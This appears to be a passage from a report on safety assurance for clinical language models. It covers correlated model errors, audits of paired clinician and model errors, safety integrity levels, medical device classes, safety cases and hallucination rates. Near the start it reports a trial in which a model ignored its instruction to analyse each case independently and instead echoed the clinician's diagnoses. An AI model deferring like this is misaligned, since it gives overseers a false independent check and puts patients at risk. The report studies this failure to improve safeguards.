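The physicians and models in the vignette study worked separately. On a ward, one usually has the other's answer before answering. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). In one group, the model analysed each case before the clinician answered. In the other, clinicians wrote down their own answers and then pasted them into the system with the case. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes the model's standing instructions to complete an independent analysis "BEFORE making any consideration" of the physician's input.

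The model did not follow that instruction reliably. The researchers examined 29 cases in which the model answered second and 29 in which it answered first. The model's list contained all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

Everett and colleagues made this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and they describe the trial's results as hypothesis-generating. The model listed five possible diagnoses, so it could include a clinician's suggestion without favouring it. The analysis did not count how many of the repeated diagnoses were wrong, and the clinicians' overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders (85% with the model first, 82% with it second). Still, the gap of 14 cases to 1 is large, and it suggests that a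 model that has read the doctor's opinion is a poor independent check on it.

The software can keep the clinician's answer from influencing the model by withholding it until the model has finished, which is more dependable than an instruction in the prompt. But showing the clinician the model's answer first can bias the clinician instead, since trials of automation bias found that physicians follow wrong advice. The two analyses stay independent only if the clinician and the model both work from the record alone and the software compares their answers afterwards. This takes more of the clinician's time than reading the model's proposal, so a hospital may have to reserve it for dangerous drugs.

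### Several models that make the same mistakes

If a hospital uses another company's model as a reviewer, the two models may still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

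When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Two models with no publicly stated connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they fail independently, and it may become weaker as models improve.

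The comparison with random choice exaggerates the effect somewhat, because many questions have one tempting wrong option that would attract people too. The 60% figure also covers only cases where both models are wrong. A fault tree needs to know how often the second model fails when the first has failed, which this figure does not measure.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. A grader that shares the dosing model's gaps in knowledge could fail in the same way, as described earlier.

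Two newer studies outside medicine also suggest that different models make correlated errors. One of them, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

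*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among models helps. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

Extra models may be better used to check the best model's answers. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, while the best model was wrong on 9.5%. An alarm that sounds whenever any other model disagrees with the best one would therefore miss at most about one in six of its errors. It would also raise a great many false alarms, because an error by any one of the 14 other models would set it off when the best model was right.

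### Auditing paired errors

A hospital cannot infer from results on law questions or rare diseases how far its own clinicians' errors overlap with those of its own model. Amoei and colleagues propose that each site measure this overlap before it adopts a model. Measuring accuracy alone is not enough, because two models can both be right in 90% of cases even if only one of them fails on the same patients as the clinicians.

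In the proposed audit, clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both answers against a standard chosen in advance, and sort each case into one of four groups. These are the counts for an invented audit of 1,000 cases, calculated from Amoei and colleagues' percentages.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
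|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong | 15 | 80 | 95 |
| Clinician right | 60 | 845 | 905 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases (95% interval 0.9% to 2.5%), which is 2.1 times as many. The correlation coefficient for the same table is about 0.1. When errors are rare, a weak correlation is enough to double the number of joint failures, so the ratio is more useful to report than the coefficient.

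Amoei and colleagues suggest that a site decide in advance how much overlap to accept, for example joint errors up to 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. Here that limit is 0.86%, and the whole interval lies above it, so the model fails. If the interval included the limit, the site would have to examine more cases or restrict the model's use. They also recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. If such harm occurs in about 1% of cases, 1,000 cases would contain only about 10 examples, enough to detect the problem but not to measure it precisely.

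Passing the test is much harder than failing it. At these error rates, a clinician and a model whose errors are independent would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the model.

For a fault tree, the hospital can use the rate at which clinicians fail when the model has failed, so it does not have to prove that the errors are independent. In the invented audit that rate is 15 out of 75, or 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 30%. Using the clinicians' overall error rate of 9.5% instead would have underestimated joint failures by about half. Like the simulated ward round, this measurement needs about 250 errors to narrow the interval to about five points either side. Finding that many model errors means checking about 3,300 cases. Clinicians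 would have to work through only the 250 cases where the model failed. They do not see the model's answers at this stage, so they cannot tell that it failed on all of them.

The PFD of a clinician who reviews the model's answers could be higher or lower than 20%. She may accept some of the 60 errors that she would have avoided on her own, but some of the 15 shared errors may involve two different wrong diagnoses, and the disagreement could alert her. Amoei and colleagues therefore want sites to repeat the audit with clinicians who use the model, and to send disagreements to a second clinician who has seen neither answer.

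As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published these four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on the cases of a hospital that plans to use it. The rare-disease study is similar in form, but its cases came from a test set. Any value a hospital now enters for P(B given A) is therefore an assumption, unless the hospital has measured it itself.

### Conditional probabilities for more than two layers

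The exact rule extends to any number of barriers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions. Its example is a robot that brings people water in their rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the rules, the second checks that the surroundings are within the limits for which the robot is certified, and the third controls the robot's movements. The probability of a safe run is the probability that the first layer succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given the first, times the probability that the third succeeds given both.

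The probability that all three barriers work is the first barrier's success rate, multiplied by the second's success rate when the first works, multiplied by the third's success rate when the first two work. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, this probability is 0.857. If engineers know only each barrier's overall success rate, for example 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, they can guarantee only that the probability is at least the sum of those rates minus 2, or 0.77.

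The paper presents one formula in the example as a lower bound, but it is an upper bound because it leaves out the correction for runs in which all three layers fail. The formula gives 0.830, while the exact value for the same inputs is 0.826. The paper also calculates the exact probability a second way and gets 0.857, so its illustrative inputs cannot all describe the same robot.

A hospital also has to notice that the robot's layers do a different job from the dosing barriers. Each layer guards against a different danger, and all three must succeed. If their failures tend to coincide, fewer runs go wrong, so assuming independence is pessimistic. The rule check and the clinician guard against the same danger, and there the assumption is optimistic. For barriers of this kind, the hospital multiplies failures:

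P(all miss) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose the hospital adds a reviewing model between the rule check and the clinician, and the reviewer stops 30 of the 60 dangerous answers that reach it. If the clinician would have caught 24 of those 30 anyway, she now misses 24 of the remaining 30. Dangerous orders fall from 30 to 24 a year, a reduction of only a fifth, even though the reviewer stops half of the dangerous answers it receives. The clinician's measured miss rate rises from 50% to 80%, although she works as carefully as before.

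Each added barrier also leaves fewer cases for testing the next one. With 30 dangerous answers a year reaching the clinician, the hospital would wait more than eight years for the 250 it needs, so it would have to create test cases known to get past both earlier checks. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such conditional probabilities among the unsolved problems of their approach, partly because several layers may use the same language model, and a single weakness in it can make them all fail at once.

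## Assigning a safety integrity level

In the dosing example, the rule check and the clinician together miss 6% of dangerous answers if they fail independently, and 15% with the invented counts that allow for dependence. Whether either figure is good enough depends on how much harm the hospital will tolerate. Functional safety engineers turn that tolerance into a required safety integrity level (SIL) before they design the protection.

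### From a tolerable rate of harm to a level

The team chooses a tolerable rate of harm, divides it by the rate it expects without protection, and looks up the resulting probability of failure on demand (PFD) in the SIL table. If clinicians ordered all 200 dangerous answers a year and 10% of those orders injured someone, the dosing model would harm 20 patients a year. Suppose the hospital tolerates 0.01 a year, or one patient in a century:

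required PFD = 0.01 / 20 = 0.0005

The required probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0005, which is a risk reduction factor of 2,000 and falls in the SIL 3 band. A combined PFD of 0.06 for the barriers would fall in the SIL 1 band, and 0.15 would be too high for any level. The barriers therefore let through 120 times as many dangerous answers as the target allows if their PFD is 0.06, or 300 times as many if it is 0.15.

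The SIL 3 target covers both barriers together. To set a target for the rule check alone, the hospital has to allow for what the clinician catches. If she misses half of the dangerous answers that get past the check, the check may miss at most 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001 of all dangerous answers, which is at the strict end of SIL 2. The check now misses 0.3 of them. A much better check would also leave her mainly with errors that are hard to spot, so her miss rate would probably rise and the check would need an even stricter target.

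A single rate for all injuries ignores their severity. Jahanian describes setting a separate tolerable frequency for each range of severity. Suppose one of the 20 patients would die and the other 19 would recover, and the hospital tolerates 0.0005 deaths and 0.1 recoverable injuries a year. The limit on deaths requires a PFD of 0.0005 (SIL 3) and the limit on injuries requires a PFD of about 0.005 (SIL 2), so the protection has to meet SIL 3. Jahanian also describes weighting each outcome by severity and comparing only the totals, but this could let a hospital offset an extra death by avoiding enough stomach upsets.

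Teams that lack numerical data can use a risk graph. They rate the consequence, people's exposure to the hazard, the chance of avoiding harm and the likelihood of the event, then read the level from a chart. In the dosing example, the chance of avoiding harm depends mostly on whether the clinician notices the error. A team that lowers the level for this reason can't also count her as a separate barrier.

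The result also depends on whose patients the tolerable rate covers. A vendor that supplies 100 such hospitals would harm 2,000 patients a year without barriers. If the vendor tolerated 0.01 a year across all its customers, the required PFD would be 0.000005, which is lower than IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim for a single system. Setting the tolerable rate per recommendation avoids this problem. The hospital's rate of 0.01 a year equals one injured patient per million recommendations, however many customers the vendor has.

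Improving the model would also lower the requirement. With the barriers at 0.06, the hospital would meet its target if the model gave a dangerous answer once in 6,000 recommendations instead of once in 50. A test to show this would need about 18,000 independent cases with no dangerous answers.

### Two tables with different answers

The PFD bands apply to functions with at most one demand a year, but the rule check has 200. IEC grades functions with more frequent demands by dangerous failures per hour. If every dangerous order counts as a dangerous failure, 12 a year is about 0.0014 an hour, almost 140 times the upper limit for SIL 1. If the barriers are dependent, the 30 dangerous orders a year are about 0.0034 an hour, more than 340 times the limit.

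The standard gives this reading some support. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces an IEC explanation from 2005. At low demand, the rate of hazards equals the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. At high demand, the explanation equates the dangerous failures per hour with the rate of hazards, which must be low enough for the risk to be tolerable. (It calls the required PFD the "risk reduction factor", the inverse of the usual meaning.)

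But if the hospital counts dangerous orders, it must also express its target in dangerous orders. One in ten injures a patient, so a tolerable rate of 0.01 injuries a year allows 0.1 dangerous orders a year, or about 0.000011 an hour, which is just above the upper limit for SIL 1. The same tolerable harm therefore leads to SIL 3 under the PFD table but to no SIL requirement under the hourly table.

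The two tables give different levels because their bands match only when demands arrive about once every 10,000 hours, or 14 months. Dividing any PFD band by 10,000 hours gives the hourly band for the same level. At 200 demands a year, the two scales differ by a factor of about 230, which is more than two levels. On either scale, 12 dangerous orders a year is 120 times the tolerable 0.1, so the hospital should give more weight to this shortfall than to the level.

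It is also unclear what counts as a failure. The chip maker Analog Devices explains that, for a single channel without periodic testing, the hourly figure is the rate of dangerous undetected failures. This definition suits equipment that works until it breaks. A rule check with no weekly limit for methotrexate has a design fault from the start, and it lets every wrong interval through. Counting 40 missed intervals as 40 failures would count that one fault 40 times. Counting only breakdowns would be worse, because the hourly rate would leave out all 60 dangerous answers that the check misses.

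The hourly measure also works best when an accident reveals the failure. A burst tank is obvious, but a wrong dose may look like the patient's illness getting worse. If the rule check stopped working and nobody noticed, about 17 dangerous answers would pass through it in a month.

In a podcast, the consultancy Kenexis argues that the once-a-year threshold between the two tables is technically wrong and that the frequency of testing should decide which method applies. A hospital that tests its rule check automatically every day has more tests than demands, so on this view it could use the PFD. The PFD seems the better choice for a dose check because it at least measures the share of dangerous answers that the check misses. This is true only if the hospital obtains the PFD by testing the check on real errors rather than from the server's breakdown rate.

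### What a level can describe

IEC 61508 separates safety functions from the equipment under control, meaning the machine or process that creates the hazard. The tank and its ordinary pressure control belong to the equipment, and the high-pressure trip performs a safety function. In the dosing example, the language model belongs to the equipment because it is the source of wrong doses, so only the rule check can have a SIL. The model's rate of dangerous answers enters the calculation as a demand rate.

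This would change if the hospital removed both barriers and relied on the model alone to prevent wrong doses. The model would then perform a safety function, since keeping the risk tolerable would depend on it, and its 200 dangerous answers a year, or 0.023 an hour, would be about 2,300 times the SIL 1 limit. A second language model that reviews the first one's answers also performs a safety function, so it makes sense to ask for its SIL even if nobody can demonstrate one.

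A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function. According to IEC's draft third edition of the standard, engineers can apply it to part of a safety function, but this doesn't give that part a final SIL. The dosing check includes fetching the patient's weight, comparing the dose with the limit and blocking the order. A company that sells only the comparison program can supply evidence for the hospital's claim, but the program alone has no SIL.

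The same draft allows the concept of a SIL to apply to hardware that runs any class of AI software. A supplier could therefore advertise a language model running on a processor suitable for SIL 2. Even if true, the claim would mean only that the processor carries out its calculations reliably, and the model could still recommend the wrong dose of methotrexate.

### Development methods that a trained model cannot show

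Achieving a SIL requires more than meeting its numerical target. IEC also grades software development work by systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses how confident engineers can be that an element is free enough of design faults for use at the corresponding SIL. IEC grades the required techniques on the same scale, and its draft software standard covers every stage from the first specification to later changes.

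| Stage | Rule check | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Pharmacists list the limits for each drug | Nobody has written down the right answer for every patient |
| Design and code | Reviewers can read each rule | Reviewers can't read the parameters as rules |
| Module testing | Programmers test each limit separately | The model has no separate module for methotrexate |
| Modification | Programmers change one limit and retest what depends on it | Retraining can change any answer |

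The third edition will add to these demands with new requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change (IEC, 2026). It will also move the traceability requirements from the individual stages into one table covering the software's whole life. A pharmacist can trace the 25 mg limit to a guideline and to the line of code that enforces it. The developer of a language model can retest the model after an update, but can't trace a particular dose to a requirement.

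Always choosing the most probable token makes a large language model's output repeatable, but it does not remove the obstacle to assigning a safety integrity level. The model still has no specification, and repeatability does not explain why its output will be correct for a new patient.

Measured performance can't fully replace these methods at high integrity levels. To show a PFD of 0.0005 with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to test its barriers on about 6,000 independent dangerous answers without a miss. For SIL 1, about 30 might be enough to show the required PFD, so the main obstacle for a learned reviewer at that level is the development requirements rather than the statistics.

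### AI in the functional safety standards

The main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The rule check in the dosing example is the second of these. The testing company Nemko points out that the document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

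TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under the existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them.
- Class III: nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of such properties and methods.

A general language model that proposes doses probably belongs in class III, because no accepted set of methods shows that its answers will be right for all the drugs and patients it may be used for. A small model that only extracts a number from a fixed form might belong in class II.

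The draft general part of IEC 61508's third edition applies to class I. It applies to class II only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, and it includes class III only through the note about hardware. The draft software part mentions classes II and III, but the sentence is so garbled that it could be read as including or excluding them. The IEC catalogue entry describes the treatment of AI as a clarification of the scope, with references to outside guidance. The new edition will therefore not provide a method for building a safety function from a language model.

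ISO/IEC is still developing TS 22440, which it intends for use alongside the functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, justifies the project by saying that existing general standards "do not comprehensively address requirements for AI safety-critical systems". The first part will contain requirements, and the third contains worked examples. The vote on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026. The third edition of IEC 61508 is also unpublished as of October 2026, so the 2010 edition remains in force.

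### Grades for medical software

Medical software developers rarely encounter SILs. IEC 62304, the software standard for medical devices, has three safety classes, and the version amended in 2015 defines them by the harm that could follow a software failure:

- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or measures outside it keep the risk acceptable.
- Class B: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible injury is not serious.
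- Class C: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible result is serious injury or death.

To assign a class, the manufacturer has to assume that the probability of the software failing is 1. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need the probability of a design fault, which nobody can calculate. The assumption also removes the 2% rate of dangerous answers from the decision. If the hospital made the same assumption in its fault tree, it would have to treat all 10,000 recommendations as dangerous. With the original miss rates, its estimate of patients harmed each year would rise from 1.2 to 60.

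Only measures outside the software system can lower its safety class. A rule check that runs as a separate system may count, but a safety reminder in the prompt does not. A daily dose of methotrexate can kill, so the dosing model belongs in class C unless outside measures make the risk acceptable.

The IEC 62304 safety class determines how much design work the manufacturer has to document. Class C requires a detailed design for each software unit, which a trained network lacks. The standard also has a category for bought-in components not developed for medical use. The manufacturer has to state what the component must do and, for the higher classes, review the supplier's published list of known faults. This works better for a database program than for a language model, because the model's supplier has no list of the doses it gets wrong.

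Device law uses another set of grades, which determine how closely outsiders examine a product before sale. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. On a literal reading, a model that doses methotrexate is in class III. Armoundas and Singh (2026) explain in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* that the EU's AI Act automatically treats medical AI as high-risk if it needs an outside conformity assessment, which they associate with class IIa and above.

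Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives. Under these rules, much decision support software falls in class I, and the manufacturer declares its own conformity. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has planned reforms that would move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

In the United States, devices fall into classes I to III, but decision support may not count as a device at all. Armoundas and Singh suggest, as a rule of thumb, that software that recommends treatment for a specific patient is typically a device, while software that summarises information a person can verify typically isn't. The statute is more permissive, because it also exempts some software that recommends treatment to clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for the recommendation and don't have to rely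 mainly on the software. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

The US exemption relies on the clinician being able to check the advice, but trials of automation bias give reasons to doubt that clinicians usually do check it. A vendor also can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer. Armoundas and Singh note that although OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a medical device, a product's claims and functions also determine its status in both the US and the EU.

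None of these grades corresponds to a SIL. Two dosing models could both fall in EU class III even if one gives dangerous answers a hundred times as often as the other, because the class depends on how severe the harm could be. The manufacturer still has to estimate the risk, but no table converts the class into a permitted failure rate.

### Setting a tolerable rate when the tool also prevents harm

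The hospital's target of 0.01 injured patients a year is invented, and there is no better figure in any standard. IEC 61508 leaves each sector to choose the levels for particular risks, and medicine has no such scheme. According to Onitiu and colleagues, under the EU regulation the manufacturer writes its own policy on acceptable risk, reduces the risks as far as possible and weighs the remaining risks against the benefits.

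The manufacturer is poorly placed to assign a safety integrity level alone. It may know how often the model errs, but the hospital is better able to measure how often its clinicians miss the errors. Onitiu and colleagues add that users can change the purpose of a language model by asking a different question. In their example, a doctor rules out a lung abscess using software intended to detect lung cancer. The manufacturer's judgment of benefit and risk in detecting cancer is of little use to a doctor ruling out an abscess.

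The tank calculation aims to reduce harm towards zero, because a high-pressure trip does not improve anyone's health. A dosing model might prevent errors as well as cause them. Suppose wrong doses would injure 5 patients a year if doctors worked without the model, and 3 a year with the model and both barriers in place. The system would miss its SIL 3 target by a factor of 300, but switching it off would injure two more patients a year.

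Railway engineers require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. By that standard, the hospital should use the dosing model if the alternative is current practice. But if the hospital applied the rule check to the doctors' own orders, and this reduced injuries from 5 to 2 a year, the language model would cause one more injury a year than this cheaper option.

The total also doesn't show who is injured. The model might prevent 4.5 of the original 5 injuries and cause 2.5 new ones, mostly in patients with severe kidney disease. The total would still be 3, but patients who were safe under the old arrangement would now bear most of the risk. A hospital could require the total harm to fall below that of the best alternative, and also set a limit for each vulnerable group. It should set these limits with patients and clinicians before it sees the test results, because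 a vendor or manager who already wants the tool can easily choose a tolerable rate that the tool meets.

### Whether to borrow the levels

The best argument for borrowing from functional safety is that the calculation requires a hospital to name a tolerable rate, count the demands and justify any claim that its barriers are independent, all of which it could otherwise leave vague. In the dosing example, the calculation shows that the protection falls short by a factor of at least 120. The hospital would not find this shortfall if it stated only that a clinician reviews every answer.

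Matching effort to risk can work without numerical targets. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, grade uses of language models in engineering by how independently the model acts and how serious its errors could be. They compare these two measures with controllability and severity in industrial standards such as IEC 61508. On their scale, the dosing model has high impact but only the second-lowest of four levels of autonomy, since a clinician must confirm each proposal. That rating helps in choosing how much validation to do, but it depends on the assumption that human confirmation gives real control.

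In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues against borrowing hardware methods such as fault trees and failure mode analysis. She argues that these methods assume parts fail at random, while AI systems fail systematically because of their design. Measuring random failures therefore does not uncover the design problems that cause harm. She recommends methods that examine the whole system, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, combined with a precise description of the conditions in which the AI should operate. Without such a description, she considers the risks of general-purpose models too numerous to assess.

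Her objection is decisive against a PFD derived from hardware breakdowns, but weaker against one that a hospital measures by presenting dangerous answers to its barriers, because that figure includes any systematic failures that occur in the test. Conventional software also fails systematically, and industry has long used SILs for it by adding development requirements to the numerical targets. Language models cannot meet those requirements, so a SIL would lead people to trust a measured error rate more than they should.

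Car makers have kept their existing safety levels and added separate rules for AI. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) describes how ISO 8800 extends the older functional safety standard for road vehicles. ISO 8800 requires developers to define and enforce the conditions for safe operation, manage the quality of training data, and show that the system behaves safely across representative situations. Similarly, a hospital could build its dose limits to a SIL, describe the language model by its measured rate of dangerous answers, and restrict the model to the drugs and patients that its tests covered.

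As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a SIL for a clinical language model. A vendor that announces one should have to name the safety function, the demand rate and the edition of the standard, and show that the claim covers more than the processor. The most believable claim would be for a conventional dose limit around the model. The current rule check would not qualify even for SIL 1, because it misses 30% of dangerous answers.

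## Arguing for safety and keeping the argument valid after changes

After a hospital has measured how well its model, rule check and clinicians perform, it still has to decide whether to switch the system on and justify that decision to others. In many industries, engineers justify such decisions with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

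The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and British railways, petrochemical plants and the military later adopted them, according to the study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. A safety case usually starts from the risks, and the makers have to show that they have understood each relevant risk and sufficiently dealt with it. The alternative is to assume that a technology is safe because its makers followed the technical standards. That assumption is weak for a language model, because a developer can follow every procedure and still produce a model that gives wrong information about methotrexate.

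### A safety case for the dosing model

Suppose the hospital has added the weekly dose limit to its rule check. The hospital's main claim is that, on the wards where it tested the system, the dosing model injures fewer than one patient a year. All the figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that defeats the sub-claim if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the model's 10,000 recommendations a year are dangerous | Clinicians judged its answers to 750 independent cases | The patients, prompt and model version are the same as in the test |
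| The rule check misses 12% of dangerous answers | The hospital ran 200 known dangerous answers through it | The model still makes the same kinds of error in the same proportions |
| Clinicians miss 18% of the dangerous answers that pass the check | A simulated ward round mixed such answers with good ones | Clinicians on a busy night read as carefully as in the simulation |
| 10% of the resulting orders injure a patient | Clinicians reviewed the records of past wrong orders | The model's errors are no more harmful than the past ones |

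10,000 × 0.02 × 0.12 × 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.43 injured patients a year

This is less than half the limit, but if all four true rates were 25% higher than the measured ones, the model would injure 1.05 patients a year and the claim would be false. Sampling error could be that large, since a test of 750 cases that finds a rate of 2% is also compatible with a true rate of 3%.

The hospital has to judge whether one injury a year is acceptable, because no measurement can settle that. If it tolerates only 0.01 a year, as in the SIL calculation, it would have to reject the system on this evidence. To accept the risk, it has to write down its reasons and who agreed to them. The reasons could include a comparison with the number of injuries that doctors' own dosing errors cause.

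Reviewers can use the last column of the table to decide where to challenge the safety case. For example, a pharmacist who knows the hospital is about to replace its record system can see that the second sub-claim may soon stop being true, even if the test supporting it was perfect. STPA can help reviewers find more objections like this.

### Hazard logs and safety cases in the NHS

In England, the supplier of a health IT product can reuse its DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but DCB0160 requires each hospital to write one for its own setting (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). The clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, is responsible for the process. The officer's tasks can include running hazard workshops and judging the evidence that the team has reduced or accepted each risk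 (NHS England, *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*).

The hazard log is the working record behind the safety case. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers for a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. An entry for the dosing model might contain:

- Hazard: a clinician orders methotrexate daily instead of weekly.
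- Cause: the model copies a wrong interval from the record.
- Controls: a weekly limit of 25 mg, then review by the clinician.
- Evidence: the weekly limit stopped 36 of 40 test answers with a wrong interval.
- Decision: the safety officer accepted the remaining risk on a stated date, for stated reasons.
- Review: the officer reopens the entry if the model, the record system or the limit changes.

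Many NHS organisations lack these documents. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them in early 2025 and received reports of 14,747 deployments of digital tools, most of which need not involve AI. Among deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had no documented assurance. A tool without a safety case may still be safe, but the hospital has no record of the assumptions its safety depends on.

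One reason is a shortage of staff time. BMJ Group's August 2026 press release about a follow-up study, *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, reports that NHS trusts averaged the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers and 107 deployments. Each full-time post would therefore cover about 80 tools. The researchers believe real capacity is lower, because most officers do this work alongside other duties.

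Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards a legal requirement, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states only that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to be mandatory, including for suppliers. NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI. Its consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

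### Explanations as safety evidence

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework, which covers AI without adding new documents. It has five checkpoints: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release. At each one, the team updates the hazard log, the safety case or another existing file with evidence about how the model reaches its outputs.

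Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated early-warning model for sepsis. The team uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and finds that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count but little on lactate and breathing rate. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team logs this as a hazard, adds data, retrains the model and repeats the analysis.

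This works because the sepsis model has a short list of named inputs. For language models, which may receive several pages of text, Gigiu proposes tracing each output to its source, showing the words the network weighted most, and summarising the model's written reasoning. Source tracing is the most useful of these because a clinician can open the source and compare it with the dose. Written reasoning is weaker evidence because it may not match the computation that produced the answer. A fluent justification may also persuade a clinician to accept a wrong dose.

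Gigiu describes explanations in one place as "core safety evidence" and in another as "corroborative rather than conclusive". The second description is easier to defend, because he also warns that SHAP and similar methods can give varying results. Nobody has yet tested the framework in live NHS use. Gigiu's advice to record every version of the prompt and guardrails is sound even if the explanations prove unreliable.

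### The York method and general-purpose models

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a more detailed method for building a safety case for a trained model. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence in the full process.

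Developers use AMLAS to turn a vague aim into a requirement that testers can measure. For example, Hawkins and colleagues start with a requirement that a car identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person.

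AMLAS is intended mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before anyone uses them, especially models that sort inputs into categories, and it covers only the machine learning component. It does not discuss general-purpose language models, but its data and training stages would fairly clearly cause trouble. A hospital could define the scope, set requirements for particular drugs, and test both the model and the whole system, but it could not complete those two stages because another company chose the data and trained the model for general use, and that company may not disclose the details. There is also no equivalent of the 10% rule for a free-text answer about any drug.

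The hospital would have to record the missing stages as a gap in the safety case and rely on its own tests and barriers instead. AMLAS would be a much better fit for a small model that only reads a patient's weight from a fixed form.

### What the AI Airlock found on hallucination

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses its AI Airlock to study real products with their makers and identify problems for regulation. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, reports on a February 2025 workshop on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. One case study was AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines and withholds an answer if it cannot find the relevant information.

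| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 333 | 80 |
| Major hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Wrongly stated that it could not answer | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |

A hallucination counted as major if it could have affected a clinical decision. By the 3/n rule, SmartGuideline's true rate could be as high as 0.9%. The 95% interval for GPT-4o is about 3% to 16%, so the improvement is convincing but its size is uncertain.

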